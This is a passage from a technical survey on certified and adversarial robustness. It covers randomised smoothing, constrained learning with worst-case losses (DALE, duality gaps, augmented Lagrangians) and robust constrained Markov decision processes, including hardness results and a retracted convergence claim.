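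The comparison does show how much less accurate networks with a guarantee are today. The WideResNet labels more images correctly under attack than CNN-7 does with no attack at all. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the training method, since the networks also differ in size and training data. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel's 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks at this radius average 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Their accuracy on unaltered images is on average 7.59 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

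### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds loosen with depth, and branch and bound slows down as the number of ReLUs grows. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems because it needs only the network's outputs, but its guarantee applies to a different function. For a network f with a single numerical output, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, define the smoothed version as

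g(x) = the average of f(x + e),

where every entry of e is independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Averaging limits how fast g can change. Moving the input by δ changes only how much weight the average gives to each noisy input. The ratio of new to old weight has mean 1 and variance exp(‖δ‖₂²/σ²) − 1. The change in g is the covariance between f and this ratio, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. If C is the variance of f(x + e), then

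|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ √C × √(exp(‖δ‖₂²/σ²) − 1).

So g changes by at most t for every δ of length up to σ√ln(1 + t²/C), whereas a test on random perturbations checks only the δ it samples.

At input 0 with σ = 0.5, the small network N outputs 0, but the smoothed network g outputs about 0.40. The variance C is about 0.091. For a tolerance of t = 0.3, g is certified to satisfy the constraint within a radius of 0.41. N violates the constraint within that radius because its output changes by up to 0.41, so certifying g provides no guarantee if N is the network deployed.

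Zhang and Frank tighten the bound by also using G, the length of the gradient of g at x. With r = ‖δ‖₂²/σ², the largest possible change becomes

√(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(r) − 1 − r) + ‖δ‖₂G.

In the small example, G is 0 by symmetry, and the certified radius rises from 0.41 to 0.53. They report significantly larger radii than an earlier smoothing method for estimating the rotation angle of handwritten digits. They also point out that earlier certificates for numerical outputs compared the smoothed network's prediction at the perturbed input with the original network's prediction at the nominal input, even though users would deploy only the smoothed network.

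A smoothed classifier returns the label that the original network gives most often to noisy copies of the input. It can correctly classify an image that the original misclassifies, or vice versa. In practice, software estimates how often the network gives each label from a finite sample of noisy copies, so each certificate holds only with high probability, and every prediction requires many evaluations of the network.

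The standard guarantee also uses the ℓ₂ norm, which makes it hard to compare with the figures above. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ₂ length 1.74. An ℓ₂ certificate must therefore have a radius of at least 1.74 to cover the whole ℓ∞ ball.

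## Learning a model under robust constraints

Adversarial and certified training both lower a worst-case loss on the training images. Neither limits how much accuracy the network may lose on unaltered images, and a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss on new data. Constrained learning states requirements such as accuracy on unaltered images as explicit constraints. Its theory covers when a model fitted to a sample also meets those constraints on the distribution the sample was drawn from.

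### The statistical problem

Let ℓ be a loss, f_θ a model with parameters θ, and (x,y) an input and its label, drawn from an unknown distribution. Two averages over that distribution matter here:

C(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] and W(θ) = E[max over δ in U of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y)].

C is the expected loss on unaltered inputs, and W is the expected worst-case loss. The learner has only N examples, so it replaces each expectation with an average over them.

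Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, put the worst case in the objective:

minimise W(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ ρ.

The solution is the most robust model among those that still do well on ordinary inputs. One could instead minimise C(θ) subject to W(θ) ≤ c, which puts the worst case in the constraint. The Lagrangians of the two problems are W + ν(C − ρ) and C + λ(W − c). If ν = 1/λ, one is a multiple of the other plus a constant, so the same θ minimises both.

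The two problems differ in how hard it is to check a finished model. Anyone can estimate C(θ) by running the model on fresh examples, so the first problem's limit is easy to verify. Verifying the second problem's limit, W(θ) ≤ c, requires an upper bound on an inner maximum at every example. A guarantee that a method nearly satisfies its constraint is therefore much less useful in the first problem than in the second.

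### How a rich class of models closes the duality gap

The usual way to solve either problem is to minimise the Lagrangian over θ, then maximise that minimum over the multiplier. For convex problems with a strictly feasible point, this gives the optimal value. Neural networks are not convex in θ, so the result can be lower than the optimal value, and the difference is called the duality gap.

Two models are enough to produce a duality gap. Let model A have C = 0.1 and W = 1.0, let model B have C = 0.5 and W = 0.6, and let the limit on C be ρ = 0.3. Only A meets the limit, so the best achievable W is 1.0. The Lagrangian is 1.0 − 0.2ν for A and 0.6 + 0.2ν for B. The smaller of the two is highest at ν = 1, where both equal 0.8, so the duality gap is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2.

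Suppose a third model outputs the average of A's and B's outputs at every input. If the loss is convex in the output, this model has C at most 0.3 and W at most 0.8. The bound on W holds because, for each δ, the loss at the averaged output is at most the average of the two losses, which is at most the average of the two maxima. The third model therefore meets the limit and does at least as well as the dual value of 0.8. If a class of models contains every such average, and some model in it meets the limit with slack, the duality gap is zero.

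In an earlier example, averaging the parameters of two good networks produced a useless one. A network of twice the width can instead average their outputs by running both networks side by side and combining the results in its last layer. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) use this argument in *Learning Samples Importance* to justify treating classes of wide networks as nearly convex. A class of fixed width does not contain all of its own averages, so some gap can remain, but it should shrink as the networks grow.

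*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) relies on a second mechanism, which does not need a convex loss. A class of functions is decomposable if using one member on any region of the inputs and another member elsewhere always gives a member of the class. Using A on a suitable half of the inputs and B on the other half gives C = 0.3, the same as averaging their losses. This requires that no single input has positive probability; otherwise, the inputs might not divide in the right proportions.

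Splicing is less helpful for a worst-case loss because a small perturbation can move an input from just inside A's region into B's, so the loss there depends on both models. The argument from averaged outputs avoids this problem. Barthakur and Chamon's losses depend only on the output at the given input, and their theory has no inner maximum.

### The 2021 bound, term by term

Robey and colleagues combine the averaging argument with a sampling argument. Let P\* be the best W(θ) under the limit, and let D̂ be the optimal value of the dual problem computed from N examples. With high probability, their bound is

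|P\* − D̂| ≤ Mα + (1 + ν̄) max(ζ_W, ζ_C).

- M limits how fast the loss changes with the model's output.
- α measures how far the class is from containing its own averages. For any weighted average of two models' outputs, some model in the class stays within α of it at every input.
- ν̄ is the larger of two optimal multipliers, one for the sampled problem and one for the problem in which all averages are available.
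- ζ_W and ζ_C are the largest differences, over all θ, between the average on the N examples and the true expectation. The first is for the worst-case loss and the second for the ordinary loss.

With M = 1, α = 0.01, ν̄ = 2 and both ζ terms equal to 0.02, the bound is 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.07. If the ζ terms fall in proportion to 1/√N, four times as much data reduces the bound to 0.04. More data does not reduce the first term, which depends only on the class of models.

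The printed first term is too small. A model that approximates an average to within α can exceed the limit on C by Mα, so the proof first tightens the limit by that amount. Tightening can worsen the optimal value by up to Mα times the multiplier of the tightened problem, but the proof omits this change when it compares two Lagrangians with different limits. If that multiplier is also 2, the first term becomes (1 + 2)Mα = 0.03. The matching result in *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) includes the multiplier. The correction matters most when robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict sharply, because the multiplier is then large.

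A large multiplier also magnifies sampling errors. If some model θ′ has zero expected loss on unaltered inputs, then the multiplier of the problem with exact averages is at most W(θ′)/ρ, by the earlier bound with slack ρ. For example, if W(θ′) = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the bound is 8.

The bound depends heavily on the assumption that ζ_W shrinks with N. This means that the worst-case loss generalises, so a network that resists perturbations around its training images resists them about equally well around new ones. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the classical results for ordinary losses do not imply this, and cite growing evidence that it holds for deep networks. A network could still be robust near every training image and fragile elsewhere, in which case more optimisation on the same sample would not help.

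The bound also assumes that the inner maximum is solved exactly, because D̂ contains exact maxima. If an attack understates the average worst-case loss by up to τ, the computed dual value can be too low by as much as τ. This error does not shrink with more data or a richer class.

A second part of the result is that some minimiser of the sampled Lagrangian has C(θ) ≤ ρ + ζ_C, though other minimisers may not. In the two-model example, A and B both minimise the Lagrangian at ν = 1, so a solver may return either, but B exceeds the limit by 0.2.

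### Replacing the worst perturbation with a distribution

The theory still requires the inner maximum at each example. Robey and colleagues replace the maximum over perturbations with one over probability distributions of perturbations, and conclude that the robust problem can be solved without finding worst-case perturbations.

The replacement comes from duality. For one example, write ℓ(δ) for the loss at perturbation δ. The worst-case loss is the smallest t with ℓ(δ) ≤ t for every δ. Giving each of these inequalities a multiplier λ(δ) ≥ 0 leads to the Lagrangian

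t + ∫ λ(δ)(ℓ(δ) − t) dδ = t(1 − ∫ λ(δ) dδ) + ∫ λ(δ)ℓ(δ) dδ.

Since t can be any number, the minimum of the Lagrangian over t is −∞ unless the multipliers λ integrate to 1. When they do, they form a probability density, and the Lagrangian equals the average loss under that density. The dual problem is to choose the density that maximises this average, which is linear in λ even if the network is neither convex nor concave in δ.

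The two problems have the same value because no average can exceed the maximum, and a density concentrated near the worst perturbation gives an average arbitrarily close to it. But usually no density attains the maximum exactly. For example, if ℓ(δ) = δ on the interval from 0 to 1, the maximum is 1, but every density gives an average below 1.

Robey and colleagues derive the best density under a cap on how concentrated it may be:

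λ(δ) = max(0, ℓ(δ) − μ)/γ.

The distribution gives zero probability to perturbations whose loss is below the cut-off μ. It weights the others by how far their loss exceeds μ, and γ scales the total probability to 1. The algorithm is based on the simplest case, μ = 0, in which a perturbation's probability is proportional to its loss.

For ℓ(δ) = δ, that density is 2δ and the average loss is 2/3. A tester who compared this average with a limit of 0.8 would pass the model, although its worst-case loss is 1. Raising the cut-off brings the average closer to the worst-case loss, but it concentrates the density on a smaller part of U. The table shows this for this example and for one in which δ consists of ten numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss is the smallest of them. The maximum loss is 1 in both cases.

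| Cut-off μ | Average loss, one number | Share of U sampled | Average loss, ten numbers | Share of U sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | all | 0.167 | all |
| 0.4 | 0.800 | 60% | 0.500 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.967 | 10% | 0.917 | 1 in 10¹⁰ |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 1% | 0.992 | 1 in 10²⁰ |

Uniform random draws would almost never land in the last two regions when the input has ten numbers, and a small colour image has 3,072 numbers. A sampler has to follow gradients to reach those regions. That works for this loss, which has a single peak, but when a network's loss has many peaks, the sampler can settle around a low one, just as an attack can.

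Sampling cannot avoid the difficulty. Suppose that a density's average loss is within τ of the maximum. The shortfall of a random draw from that maximum is never negative and averages at most τ, so it exceeds 2τ at most half the time. A few draws will then almost certainly include a perturbation within 2τ of the worst one. A fast sampler that worked for every network would therefore find nearly worst perturbations quickly, which would give a fast randomised method for 3-SAT. The claim that worst-case perturbations are not essential is correct only in the sense that the exact maximiser is unnecessary.

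Distributions do help training when several perturbations tie for the worst. In the earlier example of 2ux₁ + x₂, a step from the origin against the gradient for either worst perturbation raises the worst-case value. The two gradients average to (0, 1), and a step against this average lowers the worst-case value. A sampler that visits both perturbations equally often would find this direction, but an attack that returns only one would not.

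### From sampler to algorithm

The resulting method, Dual Adversarial Learning or DALE, samples with Langevin steps, which are gradient steps with random noise. For each image, it repeats

δ ← projection of δ + η sign(∇ log ℓ(δ) + √(2ηT) ξ),

where ξ is random noise and the temperature T controls its strength. The logarithm rises in the same directions as the loss, so with T = 0 this is ordinary projected gradient ascent. After several such steps, DALE takes a gradient step on θ to lower the loss at the perturbed images plus ν times the loss on the unaltered ones. It then raises ν if the average loss on unaltered images exceeds ρ and lowers it, though never below zero, if there is slack.

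Standard Langevin sampling, which uses normally distributed noise and no sign function, draws perturbations in proportion to ℓ^(1/T) at temperature T. For the loss δ, the average is 2/3 at T = 1, as before, but 0.99 at T = 0.01, so less noise brings the method closer to a worst-case search. When Robey and colleagues varied the noise coefficient √(2ηT) between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁶, robustness began to decline above 10⁻⁴, and they used 10⁻⁴ on CIFAR-10. DALE therefore worked best as an attack with very little noise, and its results provide little evidence about sampling in proportion to the loss.

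### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, against perturbations of up to 8/255 in each colour value. They compared DALE with ordinary training, with adversarial training on PGD examples, and with TRADES and MART, two methods that combine several losses with fixed weights. To measure robustness they ran PGD for 20 steps on the test images. (The best DALE run has ρ = 1.0 in one of their tables and 1.1 in two others. The more detailed table lists both settings, and its entry for 1.1 matches.)

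| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.7 | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, fixed ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

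At ρ = 0.7, DALE did better than every robust baseline in the table on both measures. As intended, loosening the limit ρ from 0.1 to 1.1 gradually moved the network from 93.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 1.5% under attack to the figures in the table. Training took about as long as with TRADES, roughly seven minutes per pass through the data.

Robey and colleagues tracked one run in which the network at first exceeded the limit and the multiplier rose. After several passes the network met the limit and the multiplier fell, which left more weight on the worst-case loss. They conclude that the strong results depend on this adaptive updating.

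Their figures only partly support that conclusion. A fixed multiplier of 0.1 gave 86.4% and 49.5%, which beats the adaptive run with ρ = 0.5 on both measures. The adaptive runs with looser limits reached higher accuracy under attack than any fixed multiplier, but the smallest fixed value tested was 0.1, and accuracy under attack was still rising as the multiplier fell towards it. A smaller fixed value might have matched them. The experiment does show that an adaptive multiplier is convenient, because a user can specify an acceptable loss and let the algorithm find the weight.

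The attack was also weak by later standards, since a single 20-step search is less thorough than AutoAttack. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which includes the DALE work, lists a later CIFAR-10 comparison with AutoAttack, using four attacks, 100 iterations and five restarts. The differences in the table are often one or two points, so a stronger attack could change the ranking. The accuracies are now of historical interest, since the leading network on RobustBench does far better even under AutoAttack.

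The thesis also covers later developments in this line of work. One chapter replaces the strict worst case with a probabilistic requirement. Another treats adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises a different quantity from the one the trainer minimises.

### A limit at every data point

DALE limits an average, so a few very bad examples can hide behind many good ones. *Everywhere Learning* instead minimises an expected loss subject to

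ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ≤ c for almost every (x,y),

where "almost every" allows exceptions with total probability zero. There is one constraint per possible data point, and the multiplier becomes a function λ(x,y).

This resembles a robust constraint with the data as the uncertainty set, except that the learner knows the set only through a sample, whereas in robust optimisation the modeller specifies U. Imposing the constraints at the N sampled points is optimistic, for the same reason that sampling U was.

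An example from the paper shows how optimistic learning from a sample can be. The problem is to minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x, where x lies between 0 and 1 and can come arbitrarily close to 0. The solution is θ = 0, with a value of 1. Given a sample, the learner sets θ to the smallest x in it. If x is uniform, 1,000 examples typically give θ of about 0.001 and a value of 0.998. If instead values near 0 are extremely rare, with the probability of a value below x equal to exp(1 − 1/x), 1,000 examples typically give θ of about 0.13 and a value of 0.76, and a million examples still give a value of only 0.87.

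In both cases, after 1,000 examples, the learner's θ violates the constraint at only about one data point in a thousand, but the estimate of the best achievable value can still be far off. The paper's definition of successful learning requires the constraint to hold with probability at least 1 − ε on new data. This is a chance constraint, so even complete success permits some violations.

One can see the problem in advance from the multiplier λ. Relaxing the constraint to θ ≤ x + s changes the best value to (1 − s)², which falls at a rate of 2 when s is small. All of this sensitivity comes from the single point x = 0, so λ, which is sensitivity divided by probability density, is unbounded there. Boero and colleagues show that if λ never exceeds a bound γ, the sampled dual value is within 2ζ₀ + γζ of the true one, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors of the objective and the constraint loss.

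If the bound does not hold, the learner can impose it by clipping every multiplier at γ. This is equivalent to allowing violations with a penalty of γ per unit of average violation. In the example with uniform x, the clipped solution is θ = 2/(2 + γ). With γ = 18, θ is 0.1 and the constraint fails at 10% of the data points. A lower γ makes the problem easier to learn from a sample but weakens the constraint.

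They tested the method on predicting whether a team of language-model agents would solve a coding problem. The data came from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, with far fewer examples from HumanEval. Compared with training on the average loss, the clipped version raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% in relative terms and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%. The loss on MBPP rose by 41.1%, but mostly on examples the network still classified correctly.

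Neither the theory nor the experiment contains an inner maximum. The closest case is an invariance constraint, which compares the model's output at x with its output at one fixed alteration of x, such as a rotated image. Taking ℓ to be the worst loss over all δ in U at each data point would give a robust constraint, and the general results would still apply if that loss met their assumptions. But the multipliers would then depend on the attack used to search for the worst δ. The algorithm raises a point's multiplier when its constraint fails and lowers it when the constraint seems to have slack. If the attack misses a violation, the multiplier can fall to zero, and training would then ignore the violated constraint.

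### Learning the multipliers

In *Everywhere Learning*, each training example has its own multiplier, so a new example has none. *Learning Samples Importance* trains a second network to predict the multiplier from the example. The paper proves that this adds an error proportional to how badly the second network approximates the best multiplier function. As before, the guarantee bounds the average violation, so it does not cover every point.

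One test on handwritten digits minimised the squared norm of the network's parameters, subject to the constraint that the network classify each digit correctly with a set margin. This problem also has no inner maximum over perturbations. For a linear classifier it would still amount to a robust problem, because no perturbation smaller than the margin divided by the norm of the weights can cause an error. In a deep network, small parameters limit sensitivity to perturbations only loosely, so training provides no useful robustness certificate.

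The predicted multipliers identified hard cases. A clear zero received small multipliers, while a seven that resembled a one received a large multiplier for the constraint separating those two digits. Only 0.47% of the constraints on unseen digits were active, meaning they held with no slack. The network gave an active constraint a higher multiplier than an inactive one about 92% of the time.

Results were less favourable on a power grid with 30 nodes, where the model predicts generator settings that must respect hundreds of physical limits. With predicted multipliers the average violation was 2.70%, compared with 0.49% when every example had its own multiplier. The predicted settings also cost 3.63% less than the reference optimum, which is possible only because they break some limits. For constraints meant to hold everywhere, a fivefold increase in average violation is a substantial loss,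 although Boero and colleagues describe the results as competitive.

### Removing the gap that remains

The term Mα in the 2021 bound does not shrink with more data. Two recent papers remove this kind of leftover error in different ways.

*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) traces the error to conflicting demands on the size of the class. Duality without convex losses works better with huge, decomposable classes, but small classes make it easier to generalise from a sample. Earlier work used one class for both purposes. The paper's solution uses kernel functions, which are weighted sums of similarity scores between the input and reference points. These functions can approximate any member of a huge decomposable class, and limiting their norm keeps them simple enough to learn. The learner raises this limit as the sample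 grows, quickly enough to approach the full class but slowly enough to control the sampling error.

This makes the optimal value exactly learnable, but a feasible model is harder to obtain. In the example with models A and B, the dual solution gives C = 0.3, but this is the average of A's 0.1 and B's 0.5, and neither model has that value. Rahimi and colleagues define a quantity that measures this mismatch for a given problem. If it is zero and the sampled solutions satisfy a further condition, a single feasible model can be recovered. They also prove that no fixed sample size is enough for every distribution.

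Their results cover kernel functions and limits on expected losses at the given inputs, so they leave open the case of neural networks under attack. Their argument for a zero gap also relies on splicing, which a worst-case loss disrupts.

The other approach changes the Lagrangian. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, study the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty to the usual linear one. If the multiplier is zero, it reduces to

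W(θ) + a × max(0, C(θ) − ρ)²,

with a penalty weight a > 0. For model A the penalty is zero and the total is 1.0. For model B the total is 0.6 + 0.04a, which exceeds 1.0 once a is above 10. The minimum is then 1.0, the true optimum, and A is the only minimiser. The gap has closed without a third model, because a quadratic penalty can rule out B while a linear one only trades A against B.

Boero and colleagues prove that this works for constrained learning in general if the losses are continuous and the nearly feasible, nearly optimal parameters form a closed and bounded set. The result can extend to robust losses because an inner maximum over a closed, bounded U is continuous whenever the loss is. Their guarantee that finite multipliers exist has further conditions, including that the losses are twice differentiable in θ. A worst-case loss often fails this condition because it has kinks,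 like that of |x| at zero, where one perturbation replaces another as the worst. ReLU networks also introduce kinks. The theory also assumes that a solver can minimise the augmented Lagrangian globally or nearly globally, which is not guaranteed for a network.

Their experiment trains a model on the COMPAS data set to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and limits how much the prediction may change when a protected attribute such as gender changes. The augmented method reduced the share of predictions that change with gender from 7.6% to 1.5%, and its multipliers oscillated less during training.

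This is the only experiment here whose constraints handle perturbations exactly. The possible alterations form a short list, and each has its own constraint on the average over the data, so no search is needed. The constraints therefore limit the largest of these averages, rather than the average of each person's maximum, which is stricter. Because the list is short, a learner could also compute the stricter quantity exactly by trying every alteration on every person.

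## Policies whose safety limits must hold in the worst case

Unlike a classifier, which makes one prediction per input, a robot acts repeatedly, and each action affects the situations it faces later. Its safety limits therefore usually apply to a total that builds up over time, such as the expected damage during a mission.

### Limits on a total over time

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, the controller picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves to a random next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and a transition model P lists them all. The decision here is a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward received after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at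 every step adds up to 10.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, such as 1 for every step that a robot spends in a forbidden area, and a limit b on its expected discounted total, C(π,P). The robust version requires

C(π,P) ≤ b for every P in U.

This is an ordinary robust constraint in which the transition model is the perturbation. But C is generally neither convex in π nor concave in P, because the chance of reaching a state after several steps depends on products of probabilities, so the classical theory does not apply directly.

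### An adversary that chooses separately in each state

The worst case for a fixed policy becomes tractable if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities out of each state independently of its choices in other states. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that the adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which its actions are the permitted transition probabilities and its reward is the controller's cost.

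Dynamic programming solves this problem. If V(s) is the worst-case total cost starting from state s, then V(s) equals

the largest value, over the permitted probabilities out of s, of (expected cost at s) + γ × (average V at the next state).

The solver starts with any guess for V, recomputes the right side for every state, and repeats. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ, so at γ = 0.9 it takes 44 sweeps to reduce the error below 1% of its initial size. Each maximisation in a sweep has an objective that is linear in the transition probabilities, so it is easy to solve when the uncertainty set is a norm ball or a polyhedron with a short description.

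Without rectangularity, checking even one policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this with a traveller who moves among n towns joined by one-way roads. The traveller has no choices, and the adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads leading into each town must also add up to 1, which links the adversary's choices in different towns. This condition limits the average time between visits to the starting town to n steps. The traveller earns 1 on each visit there, including the start, and the adversary can push the discounted total down to 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if some circuit visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-complete.

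### What independence costs

A rectangular adversary, which chooses the perturbation independently at each state, can be stronger than any real environment. Suppose a drone flies past two bridges, and a collision with either costs 1 but does not stop the flight. A number p between 0 and 1 describes the wind direction. The chance of hitting the first bridge is 0.2p and the chance of hitting the second is 0.2(1 − p). If the wind is steady, the expected cost (without discounting) is 0.2 for every p. A rectangular adversary can use p = 1 at the first bridge and p = 0 at the second, which raises the expected cost to 0.4. With a limit of 0.3, the planner would reject the flight even though it meets the limit in any steady wind. If the wind can turn between the bridges, 0.4 is the correct worst-case cost.

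The adversary's choices can be independent to different degrees. Suppose a storm blocks one of two roads out of a town, and the policy takes each road half the time. An s-rectangular adversary chooses separately for each state and can block only one road, so the policy gets stuck half the time. An (s,a)-rectangular adversary also chooses separately for each action, so it can block both. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also describes r-rectangular sets, in which a few independent factors each affect many states. Dynamic programming still works for these sets, and they can represent some of the links between states that the other two ignore.

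Over time, the controller may also learn which model it faces. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a policy repeatedly chooses between two doors, one of which leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing. The adversary decides at the start which door is good. At γ = 0.9, a policy that ignores the past can do no better than choose at random each time, which earns a total of 2.37. A policy that remembers the result of its first try earns 4.29. This advantage disappears if U also contains every mixture of the two models, because the adversary can then make each door lead to the reward half the time. Grand-Clément shows that memory never improves the worst-case reward when U is convex, closed and s-rectangular. A modeller who enlarges U to make it convex may therefore lose the benefit of learning.

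### When the objective and the limit have different worst cases

A Lagrangian is easy to minimise when there is a single known transition model. For a fixed multiplier λ, the objective cost plus λ times the safety cost is itself a cost, so the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Gradient descent solves it if every state has some chance of being the starting state. In the robust problem, the objective and the safety cost may have different worst-case models, in which case their weighted sum is not the total cost under any single model.

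In the following example, a rover in a shelter decides every hour whether to wait or leave, and p is the probability that it waits. Leaving uses 1 unit of energy and ends the mission. The planner considers two models and minimises worst-case energy use, subject to a limit of 0.2 on worst-case damage.

- In the calm model, waiting has no effect, and the rover faces the same choice an hour later.
- In the flood model, waiting causes 0.2 units of damage and ends the mission.

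At γ = 0.9, the calm model gives the worst-case energy, a total of (1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p), and the flood model gives the worst-case damage, a total of 0.2p. The best policy is to always wait, which uses no energy and just meets the damage limit. The last column of the table adds the two worst-case totals with λ = 1, leaving out the constant −0.2.

| Probability of waiting, p | Worst-case energy | Worst-case damage | Sum |
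|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.020 | 1.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.100 | 1.009 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.706 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Gradient descent that starts at p = 0 stays there. Suppose the rover waits with a small probability p. In the calm model, if it waits, it almost certainly leaves an hour later and uses nearly the same energy, discounted by 10%. This saves only about 0.1p, while the damage in the flood model rises by 0.2p. The sum therefore rises at first, although it would eventually fall to 0.2 as p increases. With λ = ½, the slopes of the two terms cancel exactly at p = 0.

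The best achievable energy is 0, and every λ from 0 to 5 also gives a dual value of 0, so neither a duality gap nor a badly chosen multiplier causes the trap. The trap also requires more than one model. If waiting caused 0.2 units of damage every hour in the calm model too, waiting forever would cause 2 units of damage in total, and leaving at once really would give the lower sum. A method that lowers λ while the limit has slack would free this rover once λ fell below ½, but it would not be guaranteed to escape such traps in general.

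Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues proved in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) that this conflict can occur for every discount factor γ. For each γ, they construct a problem with two models in which the Lagrangian has a strict local minimum at some policy, with a value at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)) above the global minimum. At γ = 0.9, this bound is about 1.7, and a total cost can be at most 10. For some limits, the multiplier in their example is also optimal for the dual.

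### A remedy and its retraction

Their remedy uses the epigraph form, with a target y for the objective. For a given y, the method looks for a policy that minimises

the larger of (worst-case objective − y) and (worst-case safety cost − b),

with one more term for each further limit. The target is achievable within the limits if this minimum is zero or less, and bisection finds the lowest achievable y. Each policy update follows the gradient of the largest term only, so gradients from different terms are never added together. For the rover at p = 0, with y = 0, the energy term is 1 and the damage term is −0.2. The method follows the energy gradient alone and reaches p = 1.

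The 2024 paper also claimed that its method was guaranteed to find a policy within ε of optimal after on the order of 1/ε⁴ worst-case evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. This claim is false, and the paper now opens with an erratum that withdraws it. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues explain that the proof treated a set of gradients as interchangeable with the set of their averages. When two models tie for the worst case, their slopes can average to zero, as the slopes 1 and −1 of |x| do at x = 0. The policy can then be a local minimum even though it could be improved under either model alone.

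Their counterexample needs only one cost. A system has two ordinary states and a costly state, which adds 1 per visit.

- In model 1, action a₁ always leads to state 1. Action a₂ is harmless in state 2, where the system stays put, but in state 1 it leads to the costly state and from there to state 2.
- Model 2 is the same with states 1 and 2 swapped.

The system starts in each ordinary state with probability 0.45 and in the costly state otherwise. The worst-case cost is 0.1 for always choosing a₁ and 0.505 for always choosing a₂. But small steps can't improve a policy that always chooses a₂. In either state, occasionally taking a₁ would, under one of the two models, move the system out of the safe state and into the one where a₂ is costly. With a small enough step size, gradient descent that starts at this policy stays close to it forever.

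Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy meets all the limits, even if U is (s,a)-rectangular, so no fast method can do this in every case unless P = NP. Their proof encodes a 3-SAT formula, with one safety cost per clause. The worst-case model for each cost sends the system to the corresponding clause, where the policy picks one of the clause's three variables and then chooses "true" or "false" for it. The choice for a variable can't depend on which clause led there, so a policy that meets every limit amounts to an assignment that satisfies the formula. At γ = 0.9, each limit is 8.18, and if no assignment satisfies the formula, every policy exceeds some limit by at least 0.37.

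The inner maximum was hard to compute for a neural network with fixed parameters, but dynamic programming can quickly compute a policy's worst case for each cost. Finding a policy that meets all the limits together is the hard part. A planner can therefore check any policy that a search produces, but a failed search does not show that no safe policy exists.

Gradient descent does have a guarantee for a single worst-case objective under extra conditions. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that it works if every policy has only one worst-case transition model, or if one worst-case model makes every action in every state at least as costly as the other worst-case models do. Every starting state must again have positive probability. The first condition covers problems where only the costs are uncertain. A modeller can also enforce it by penalising the adversary for moving away from a nominal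 model, but this weakens the worst case that the limit protects against. (Whether s-rectangular sets are enough for gradient descent is an open question.)

The experiments in the 2024 paper do not depend on the withdrawn theorem. They used randomly generated problems with five limits and averaged the results over ten runs. The epigraph method quickly found policies that met the limits and had low cost, both with five possible models and with an (s,a)-rectangular set. A standard Lagrangian method and a version that averaged its policies each failed in at least one setting. This is decent evidence that the epigraph method avoids some of the Lagrangian methods' failures on small problems.

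Tests on larger control problems often don't search for the worst model. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any moment, rather than the total, for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. Training used dynamics perturbed at strength σ = 2.0, and the test used σ = 1.5. The policy stayed below its limit and earned the highest reward of the methods compared. But the test perturbation was milder than in training, so the result is little evidence of how the policy performs in the worst case.

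### Errors in what the policy observes

The other robust version keeps the transition model fixed and perturbs the policy's observations. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses the standard definition, in which an adversary replaces the true state s at each step with some s̃ that differs from it by at most ε in every entry. The policy chooses its action based on s̃, but the system transitions from s.

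This adversary also chooses separately in each state, so dynamic programming applies. Its options in a state are the actions that the policy would take for some observation in the box around that state. If the policy is a neural network, finding those actions is the same kind of problem as finding the worst perturbation of an image. Linear relaxation gives a set that contains them all, so the computed cost is an upper bound on the worst case.

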